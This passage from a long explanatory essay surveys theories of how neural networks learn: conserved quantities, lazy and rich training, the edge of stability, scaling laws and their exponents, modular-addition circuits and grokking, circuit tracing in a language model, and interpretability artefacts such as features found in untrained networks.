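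One result carries over to nonlinear networks more securely. In the equations for *a* and *b*, the quantity *a*² − *b*² never changes, because *a*² and *b*² always change at the same rate. This follows from a symmetry. Multiplying *a* by some number and dividing *b* by the same number leaves the output unchanged, as did doubling the weights into unit A of the six-weight network and halving the weight out of it. Networks that replace negative sums with zero share this symmetry, so they have similar conserved quantities when the training steps are very small. Simon and colleagues report that training on random batches breaks these conservation laws only weakly and in predictable ways.

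According to *Neural networks*, a gold standard of understanding would be an exact solution for networks of any depth, trained on any data. Researchers have solved some special nonlinear cases, but each covers only part of what happens in an ordinary network.

### Very wide networks

The mathematics of a nonlinear network often becomes simpler as the number of units in each hidden layer goes to infinity. The result depends on how theorists keep the output from growing with the width.

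Suppose a network has *N* hidden units, and unit *i* contributes *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ to the output, where every weight starts at 1 or −1 at random. The contributions partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √*N* in size, and dividing it by √*N* gives a starting output of about 1 in size. Training can then raise the output by 1 by moving each *a*ᵢ by 1/√*N* in the direction that raises the output. With 10,000 units, each *a*ᵢ moves by only 0.01, which is 1% of its starting size, but this is enough because the effects on the output add up instead of cancelling.

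If the network divides by *N* instead, the same change in output requires each *a*ᵢ to move by 1, a change as large as its starting value.

Theorists call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. In lazy training, the hidden units respond to each input almost exactly as they did before training, so the network only learns how to combine the random features it started with. This makes lazy networks as easy to analyse as linear regression. Theorists can predict their average error on new data, and they show double descent. The theory explains lazy training accurately, but most successful networks do not train this way. They develop features suited to their task, and often need much less data than lazy networks do.

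Networks of ordinary size also show the difference. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions that the three units used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, yet the loss still fell. A falling loss therefore does not show whether a network's internal features have changed.

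Many theorists suspect that real networks approximate infinite ones, much as a weather model's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, and admit that nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that researchers could not get any other way.

### The edge of stability

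Real gradient descent takes steps of a definite length, which can be too long. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is roughly ½*cx*², where *x* is the distance from the lowest point and *c* is the curvature. The slope there is *cx*, so a step with learning rate *r* changes *x* to

*x* − *rcx* = (1 − *rc*)*x*

The error shrinks only if 1 − *rc* lies between −1 and 1, so *c* must be below 2/*r*. For a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200.

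| Curvature | Each step multiplies the error by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | Slides down one side of the valley |
| 150 | −0.5 | Jumps across the valley but ends up closer to the bottom |
| 200 | −1 | Jumps back and forth forever |
| 210 | −1.1 | Is 117 times further away after 50 steps |

A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest one the sharpness. By this calculation, training should fail if the sharpness exceeds 2/*r*.

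Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of networks during training, using all the training examples at every step. The sharpness tended to keep rising, which they called progressive sharpening. In one image network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. In another, trained with a learning rate of 0.01, it climbed to 200 and the weights began to swing back and forth, further each time, as the calculation predicts. About 215 steps later the loss jumped, but in the long run it kept falling, with many small rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

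The same thing happened with different architectures, tasks and learning rates. After the learning rate was lowered from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness rose again until training was back at the edge. Learning rates low enough to avoid the edge altogether made training much slower.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why training does not diverge, building on earlier work by Alex Damian and others. The calculation for a valley assumes a fixed curvature, but in a network the curvature depends on the other weights. Consider the loss ½*yx*², in which the weight *y* is the curvature in the direction of *x*. The slope in the direction of *y* is ½*x*², which is never negative, so gradient descent lowers *y*, and does so faster when *x* swings widely. With a learning rate of 0.01, a swing of size 1 lowers the curvature by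 0.005 per step, and a swing of size 10 lowers it by 0.5. When the sharpness is above 2/*r*, the swings grow, which reduces the sharpness until it falls below 2/*r* and the swings shrink.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues average over these swings to get an equation for the smoothed path of the weights, which they call a central flow. Its predictions closely matched the smoothed loss curves of several practical architectures. The derivation is informal, covers only training on all examples at once, and assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it. Theorists have proved that sharpening occurs in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for it in realistic ones. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpening happens only if the sharpness at which training would stabilise is higher than the initial sharpness and the learning rate leaves room for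 sharpness to rise.

Engineers train language models on random batches, usually with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. The 2021 experiments had already shown that the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value under ordinary gradient descent on random batches. Measuring sharpness directly also takes too much computation for large models. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead measured how far a model can move in its current direction before the loss rises, which takes only five or six runs of the model. They found progressive sharpening in OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights).

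In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) proposed a definition of the edge of stability that also covers training on random batches. They took a snapshot of a model, replaced its loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected for negative curvature, and simulated training at various learning rates. The model counts as being at the edge if the simulation diverges at a learning rate close to the actual one. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

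The study covered over 3,000 snapshots from more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. Most runs spent time at the edge. The effect disappeared when the learning rate became small enough, as it can towards the end of training, or when the batches were too small. Models trained with excessive learning rates went far beyond the edge and ended with a higher loss. One set of runs used about ten times the rate at which the simulation blew up.

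Cai and colleagues found that the quadratic approximation also fails because the loss curves downwards in some directions. In those directions *c* is negative, so 1 − *rc* is greater than 1 however small the learning rate is. The approximation therefore always diverges eventually, although real training does not. They observed this throughout their language-model runs.

The edge of stability meets several of the seven requirements. It gives a number that experimenters can check, and when they changed the learning rate *r*, the sharpness changed accordingly. A short calculation shows why the sharpness stops rising near 2/*r*, and researchers know some of the conditions under which the law fails. The main gap is that nobody can explain why the sharpness of realistic networks rises at all, and without that rise training would never reach the edge.

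### Scaling laws

Imbue, a company that supports the research of Simon and colleagues, compared scaling laws and the edge of stability to the gas laws when it announced their paper in April 2026. Chemists and physicists established the gas laws by measurement long before anyone derived them from the motion of molecules. Scaling laws are the harder case for learning mechanics because companies rely on them but theorists cannot yet derive them.

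Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). When neither data nor computing power was the bottleneck, the loss on new text followed a power law:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*c/*N*)^0.076

Here *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and *N*c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. The loss followed similar laws for the amount of data and the computing power used. The small exponents mean that progress is steady but expensive:

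| What increases | Exponent | Doubling it multiplies the loss by | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.95 | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 0.94 | about 1,500 times |
| Computing power | 0.050 | 0.97 | about 1 million times |

The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. When Kaplan and colleagues tested the models on other kinds of text, such as books, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in much the same way. They noted that the power laws must eventually level off, since the loss cannot reach zero, and that constants such as *N*c have no fundamental meaning because they depend on how the text is divided into tokens.

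Kaplan and colleagues used their formulas to work out how best to use a given amount of computing power, *C*. They concluded that the number of parameters should grow as *C*^0.73 and the amount of data only as *C*^0.27. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others revised it, and researchers who study the best use of computing power now assume that data should grow in proportion to model size. With a thousand times more computing power, the old rule makes the model 155 times larger and the dataset 6.5 times larger, while the newer rule makes both about 32 times larger.

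The revision shows that a law can fit its measurements over many orders of magnitude and still lead to poor advice. The formulas summarized experiments, so nobody could derive from a deeper principle how they should combine as a budget grows.

### Can anyone predict the exponents?

Theorists have proposed many explanations for the power laws. The exponents might reflect the dimension of the data, how networks pack many features into few units, or a power law in how often different skills are useful. They may also depend on the architecture and the training algorithm. Theorists can easily devise an account that yields *some* power law, so predicting the exponent is a much better test.

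Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did this for the exponent that relates loss to data. They use two facts about text. The first is that earlier tokens help predict the next one, with diminishing returns. The loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the previous *n* tokens exceeds the lowest possible loss by an amount proportional to *n*^−γ. The second is that the correlation between tokens *n* places apart weakens as *n*^−β.

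A network trained on *P* tokens cannot detect correlations that are weaker than the random fluctuations in its data, which are about 1/√*P* in size. It can therefore use context only up to the distance *n*\* at which the two are equal:

(*n*\*)^−β = *P*^(−1/2), which gives *n*\* = *P*^(1/(2β))

If the network quickly learns to make good use of all the context within that distance, its remaining excess loss is proportional to (*n*\*)^−γ, or

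*P*^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β for two collections of text and calculated the exponents:

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by language models | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText, articles from Wikipedia | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained small language models on different amounts of each text, and the loss fell at about the predicted rates. The theory also implies that learning curves for different context lengths should lie on a single curve after suitable rescaling, and they did.

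This is impressive because nobody adjusted the exponent to fit the loss curve it predicts. But the prediction does not come from text alone. There are too many possible contexts to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The assumption about quick learning also concerns networks, and they expect it to fail for shallow ones. In their experiments the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest current models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. The formula also does not cover model size or computing power.

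Other work suggests that power laws can arise in more than one way. Maissam Barkeshli and others found them in networks trained on random walks through graphs, though those data have no explicit power-law structure. Simon and colleagues regard Cagnetta and colleagues' work as progress, but conclude that no framework yet predicts the exponents robustly across realistic settings. They list this problem among the ten open problems they expect the field to solve within a decade.

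### When a law explains

Räz defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a scaling law answers some such questions. For example, one of two similar models may have a lower loss because it has ten times as many parameters, and over this range the loss depends strongly on size and hardly at all on shape. This is information about what makes a difference to the loss, and experimenters can check it by training a larger model.

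However, calculating a quantity from a law is not enough to explain it. Kaplan's formula predicts a loss of about 2.38 for a model with a billion parameters. We can also use the formula to infer a billion parameters from a loss of 2.38, but the loss is not the reason the model has that many parameters. To tell which quantity explains the other, we need to know which one an engineer can change and what then happens to the other.

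A fitted scaling law also doesn't explain its own exponent. It gives no way to calculate how fast the loss would fall on a different kind of text, just as Kepler's rule gave no way to calculate a planet's year around a heavier star. One can try to calculate the exponent with the formula γ/(2β). If the correlations in a text fade faster with distance while γ stays the same, β is larger, so the exponent is smaller and extra data should help less. If further experiments confirm this, the formula will explain why data help as much as they do.

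### Contact with the largest models

The laws that theorists explain best are mostly those they have tested on networks least like the most capable models in use. The exact solution is for linear networks, and central flows leave out random batches. Scaling laws guide large training decisions across the industry, as Cagnetta and colleagues note, but nobody can derive their exponents for the models being trained.

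Simon and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in their daily work. In published responses to their paper, critics object that learning mechanics has mostly reproduced results experimenters already had, and that its applications are weak for a paper that announces a theory of deep learning. They accept that rules for setting the learning rate in larger models are an exception, but argue that engineers could have found these by experiment or with very simple calculations.

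The criticism is largely fair about what the theory has contributed so far, but it doesn't show that the explanations are wrong. Deriving a known result can still explain it, as Newton did for Kepler's ellipses. However, Newton's theory also applied well beyond the planets, and learning mechanics has few successes of that kind on large models. One such success would be to predict the exponent for a new body of text before anyone trains a large model on it.

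Critics also point out that even a complete learning mechanics would not show which algorithm a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues agree, and leave that work to mechanistic interpretability. This limit is unavoidable because learning mechanics describes aggregate quantities. By Kaplan's formula, for example, doubling a model from one to two billion parameters lowers its loss from about 2.38 to 2.25. The loss is an average over many tokens, so it does not show which sentences the larger model can now complete correctly, or how it does so.

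## What does finding the algorithm inside a network explain?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the steps by which a trained network turns an input into an output. They look for features, which are things the network represents internally, and for circuits, which are connected parts that compute with those features. If they succeed, they can write down the network's algorithm, as anyone can for the six-weight network. They can then change part of the network and check whether its behaviour changes as the algorithm implies.

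### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be:

- model-level: it concerns the network itself, not the prompts, tools and other software around it
- ontic: the parts it mentions really exist in the network and are not just convenient fictions
- causal-mechanistic: it follows the chain of causes from input to output without gaps
- falsifiable: a test could prove it wrong

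They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which is matching a network's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which is matching its internal steps. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate values it implies match those in each layer. For example, the false explanation of the six-weight network in terms of squares and roots gives the right outputs, but for the inputs 5 and 2 it implies an intermediate value of 9, whereas the hidden units pass on 3 and 0.

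Ayonrinde and Jaburi also follow Harding's 2023 proposal that a pattern inside a network represents a property only if three conditions hold. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and copying the pattern into the network while it processes a different input must cause predictable errors. The linear probes for force in the orbit networks tested only whether the information was present.

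### Addition on a clock

The best-understood case is a small network that adds numbers much as you would add hours on a clock. Each hour on a 12-hour dial takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2. This is also the remainder when 9 + 5 = 14 is divided by 12, but adding angles gives it without any division.

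In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 make 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turned each number into a list of 128 values and combined the lists using attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. The result went through 512 hidden units, which produced a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

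A network has no hand to turn, but it can work with the coordinates of a point on a circle, which are the cosine and sine of its angle. If *w* is the angle for one step around the dial, two standard identities give the coordinates of a sum:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 9 on the ordinary clock, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are −0.866 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.866, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

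The network then scores each possible answer *c* with a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This is the cosine of the angle between the sum and the candidate, so it is largest when they coincide. On the clock, the score is 1 for 2, 0.866 for 3, and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side.

On a dial with 113 numbers, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1. The network widens this margin by adding the scores from five dials. On a dial of frequency *k*, each step covers *k*/113 of a full turn, and this network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each wrong answer is far from the sum on at least one dial. If all five dials counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

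### How the researchers checked it

Much of the evidence comes from the weights and internal values. As the input runs from 0 to 112, the values representing it rise and fall in regular waves. Almost all of the waves' strength is at six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. A single frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 hidden units. The weights that turn hidden units into answer scores can be reduced to ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The cosine formula, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explains 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores.

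Waves like these could still be a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured its loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 hidden units with the waves that describe them | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the hidden layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the answer scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten patterns from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

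Without the ten patterns, the network does worse than if it gave every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. These interventions are strong evidence that the network uses the waves, and the lower losses in the table suggest that what the explanation leaves out is mostly noise. The explanation is not quite complete, because no single frequency describes the remaining 79 hidden units well.

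Unlike a test score, the mechanism explains why the network succeeds on pairs that were not in its training data. It does so because the identities hold for every pair. Knowing the mechanism also lets a researcher predict which changes to the network will ruin its answers.

### Grokking

The network's accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands of steps. Then, after about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had described such late jumps in 2022 and called them grokking.

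Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for traces of it earlier in training. They removed either the five key frequencies or everything else from the partly trained network's answer scores, then measured the loss. The resulting losses work as progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour.

| Phase | Steps | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies | Test loss |
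|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network starts to depend on the five frequencies even for pairs it has already memorised. The algorithm is therefore mostly in place before test accuracy jumps, but the memorised answers still interfere with it on new pairs. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, then removes the memorised part because the algorithm fits the training pairs with smaller weights.

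*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this case to argue that mechanistic work can reveal how a network learns an algorithm as well as how it runs one. But here it did so only in hindsight, because the progress measures depend on knowing which frequencies the trained network uses. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would happen.

Researchers have since studied the timing itself. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and fitted a power law to the time before they generalised. Doubling the training data cut this time by a factor of about four, whereas doubling the networks' width cut it by a factor of only about 1.2. The law accounts for 73% of the variation but, like the scaling laws for language models, is only a fit to measurements.

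Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive the delay from the equations of training. Weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero, so the outputs never quite reach their targets, even when every training answer is correct. In a two-layer network, the share of a pattern that remains unlearned after the initial fit is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the strength of weight decay and Λ measures how strongly the current features can change the output along that pattern. With λ = 0.01, the share is about 2% if Λ is 1 and 50% if Λ is 0.02. The patterns that the starting features handle worst therefore keep the largest errors, and those errors slowly strengthen the features that the task needs. In the terms of learning mechanics, training begins as lazy and becomes rich.

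The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay) when weight decay is weak, and Pracher and colleagues found this relation across a grid of 7,560 settings. Kataria's fit shows a weaker effect. Doubling both the learning rate and the weight decay cuts the delay to about 45% of its original length under the fit, compared with 25% under the theory. The two studies trained different kinds of network, which may explain the difference. Pracher and colleagues also point out that linear models with fixed features can show the same relation, so the timing alone cannot confirm that changing features cause the delay.

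It is also unclear how much grokking depends on weight decay. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, but *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model that generalises late even without weight decay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes grokking to competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not call this a mechanistic explanation, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency rather than on parts found in the network.

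### Why training produces waves

The algorithm does not explain why gradient descent arrived at cosines, which nobody had built into the network. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain this for a simpler network with two layers and no attention. At the start of training, each hidden unit's random weights are a mixture of waves of every frequency. All the waves grow, but a wave grows faster the larger it is and the better its input and output weights are aligned. A small initial advantage therefore reinforces itself, as did the growth of the product of two weights in the deep linear network, until one frequency dominates each unit. The proof covers early training, with small starting weights and units that square their summed inputs.

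This explains why a unit ends up with a single frequency and why two training runs can end up with different frequencies. It also helps explain how individually unreliable units give the right answer together. Each unit contributes the correct signal plus errors that depend on its own wave, and most of these errors cancel when many units with differently shifted waves are added together.

He and colleagues also trained a network to add modulo 23 and then replaced the rule its hidden units apply to their sums. The usual rule, used in training, changes negative sums to zero. The network still got every answer right when its units took the absolute value or the square of the sum instead. When they passed on the sum unchanged or cubed it, accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. Absolute values and squares are the same for a sum and its negative, and the algorithm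 depends on the part of the usual rule that shares this property. Nobody could have learned this from the network's accuracy before the change.

### One task, two algorithms?

Another network may solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They concluded that some used the Clock, their name for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and that others used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

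The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies inside the dial in the direction of 7, and so does the midpoint of 8 and 6. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is the point at 1, directly opposite 7. All three pairs add up to 2 on a clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is closest to, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on.

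This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is that of 11 and 5, although the answers are 2 and 4. The formulas for the answer scores reflect the weakness:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the dial. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence on *a* − *b* in networks whose attention they had held constant. When they isolated a single dial in one of these networks, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Accuracy rose from 33% with one dial to 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one dial are usually not opposite on another.

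Complete networks of both kinds answered every question correctly, so test accuracy could not distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention could depend on the input. Networks mostly learned the Pizza below a certain level of dependence and the Clock above it, and this level was higher for wider networks. The researchers suggest that the Clock needs attention to multiply its inputs, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units easily compute. Some networks seemed to combine the two. In one set of experiments with single-layer transformers, only about a third of the fully accurate networks had arranged the numbers in clear circles.

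McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these two algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract one, which also covers networks without attention and networks with up to four layers. Each hidden unit responds when the answer belongs to a rough group of candidates, and combining the groups from several frequencies leaves only one candidate. They compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

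This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings, since one abstract algorithm can have several implementations. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They compared hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They also re-examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type, and found that the inputs to the hidden units formed nearly the same disc in both, as the Pizza implies.

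Any single account must still fit the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the answer scores. Everyone involved accepts that the networks represent numbers by waves and combine several frequencies to pick the answer, and they disagree only about the step in between. But nearly three years after Nanda and colleagues described their network as fully reverse-engineered, researchers still disagreed about that step in networks of the same kind.

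Results on other tasks are mixed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) used the addition result to test whether different networks learn the same mechanism, and proposed a generalised version of that mechanism for other operations, including permutations (ways of reordering a list). McCracken and colleagues report that later work found a different mechanism for permutations in networks trained under identical conditions.

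Multiplication modulo 113 also seemed to require a messier algorithm, because the weights contained waves of nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces these many frequencies to the order in which researchers had put the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the weights again show only a few frequencies, and the network can be seen to multiply by adding exponents modulo 112. A mechanism can therefore look complicated just because researchers have described it in the wrong terms.

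### Tracing a language model

For modular addition, researchers knew what the network was supposed to compute and could test every possible input. But a language model does many tasks, and a single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, through a substitute whose parts are easier to interpret. They trained the substitute to reproduce the outputs of the model's hidden layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

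The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method. The researchers tested a substitute for a smaller language model, and it chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. To study a particular prompt, they add a correction wherever the substitute's internal values differ from the original's, which makes the outputs match exactly. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activated which others on the way to the output. Because the corrections guarantee the match, it is no evidence that the graph shows the right steps, and that evidence has to come from interventions on the original model.

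One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might do this through a memorised link between the two cities or through an intermediate step that represents the state. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, and the model uses both routes.

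Lindsey and colleagues tested the Texas step by changing the model's internal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is close to the test of misleading a network in a predictable way, and is good evidence that the features represent the state and that the answer depends on them.

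The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as selected successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method itself causes some of the gaps because it takes the model's attention as given. A graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there. Anthropic's plain-language post on the two papers, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says its researchers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

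Work from 2026 extends circuit tracing but does not remove these limits. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to FLUX.1, an image generator, but also has to hold the attention fixed for each prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that removing the corrections severely disrupts the model. The model therefore cannot work properly with the readable features alone, whereas the addition network performed slightly better without the parts that its explanation left out.

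A graph of one prompt also covers much less than the clock algorithm, which applies to all 12,769 pairs. The Dallas graph describes one sentence, and even the question about Oakland needed its own graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read circuits directly from the substitute's weights, which are the same for every prompt. This worked for adding small numbers, but elsewhere the weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs because many of the connections between features were interference. A graph also doesn't explain why training produced both the Texas step and the shortcut, or whether another model would have either. Researchers needed a separate analysis of training and comparisons across hundreds of networks to answer such questions about the waves in the addition network.

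## How can an explanation be told from a story that merely fits?

The number of primes among a network's weights seems to explain two well-known puzzles of deep learning. Jeffares and van der Schaar rounded each weight to the nearest whole number and counted the primes, first in networks of increasing size that showed double descent and then in a network that grokked. In both experiments, averaged over ten runs, the count closely followed performance on test data, even though calculating it doesn't require the test labels. They also supplied a mock theory, in which hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data lead training to favour prime weights.

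The theory is deliberately absurd. The number of prime weights depends on how large the weights are and how many there are, and would do so even if primes had no special role in training. In the grokking experiment, most weights start so small that they round to 0, and neither 0 nor 1 is prime. The weights grow later in training, when test accuracy also rises, and some of them then round to 2, 3 or 5. In the double-descent experiment, larger networks also have more weights to count. Anyone who believed the theory might try to improve networks by controlling how many of their weights are prime, which Jeffares and van der Schaar call a dead end.

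### Ad hoc hypotheses and broad theories

Jeffares and van der Schaar call the prime theory a narrow ad hoc hypothesis, meaning an account fitted to one phenomenon with no reliable implications for anything else. They borrow the idea from Karl Popper, who in 1935 criticised patches that only restore a theory's agreement with an experiment. A broad explanatory theory concerns something general, such as how error changes as models grow. Surprising phenomena help test such theories. Double descent, for example, contradicts the classical U-shaped error curve, so an engineer whose model gets worse as it grows may have reason to make it larger still.

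Their evidence comes from three popular topics: double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could match its accuracy if trained alone. By June 2025, the papers that introduced the three had 7,272 citations between them, yet the phenomena rarely matter in practice. Double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models, and grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets. Researchers originally found lottery tickets by training the whole network first, which defeats the purpose. Most of the practical benefits were by-products. Work on grokking, for example, led one group to discover a numerical instability in the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, and to design a more stable alternative.

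Jeffares and van der Schaar consider the objection that some research is driven only by curiosity, and answer that most people in this field want their work to be useful eventually. To the objection that nobody can know in advance which theory will be useful, they reply that a noisy estimate of usefulness is better than a random one.

These are good reasons to choose one research project over another, but usefulness doesn't show that an explanation is true of a network, so researchers need other tests for that. A correct explanation of grokking in tiny networks would still be correct if no engineer ever used it. Jeffares and van der Schaar also note that replacing the number of primes with the size of the weights would remove the confusion without necessarily teaching anyone much.

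### Trying the same tool on an untrained network

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found brain areas that seemed to respond to the emotions. This happened because the analysis used many statistical tests without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives.

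*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar artefacts in research on neural networks. Its simplest demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. This model has learned nothing, but some of its internal values correlate with whether a sentence is positive or negative. A correction for the number of tests would remove those correlations. A probe trained on the model's layers also identifies the sentiment better than chance, because random weights still preserve information about the words in a sentence. Sentences that contain "wonderful" produce different internal values from sentences that contain "dreadful", and the probe can learn to associate that difference with sentiment even though the model has not.

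Saliency maps, which Sullivan had counted among the tools that make networks less opaque, were an early example of this problem. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that these maps can still highlight plausible parts of an image after the network's weights have been randomized. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks convincing to people who know where the bird is, even if the network has learned nothing about birds. In 2025 Heap and colleagues reported a similar result for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in untrained language models.

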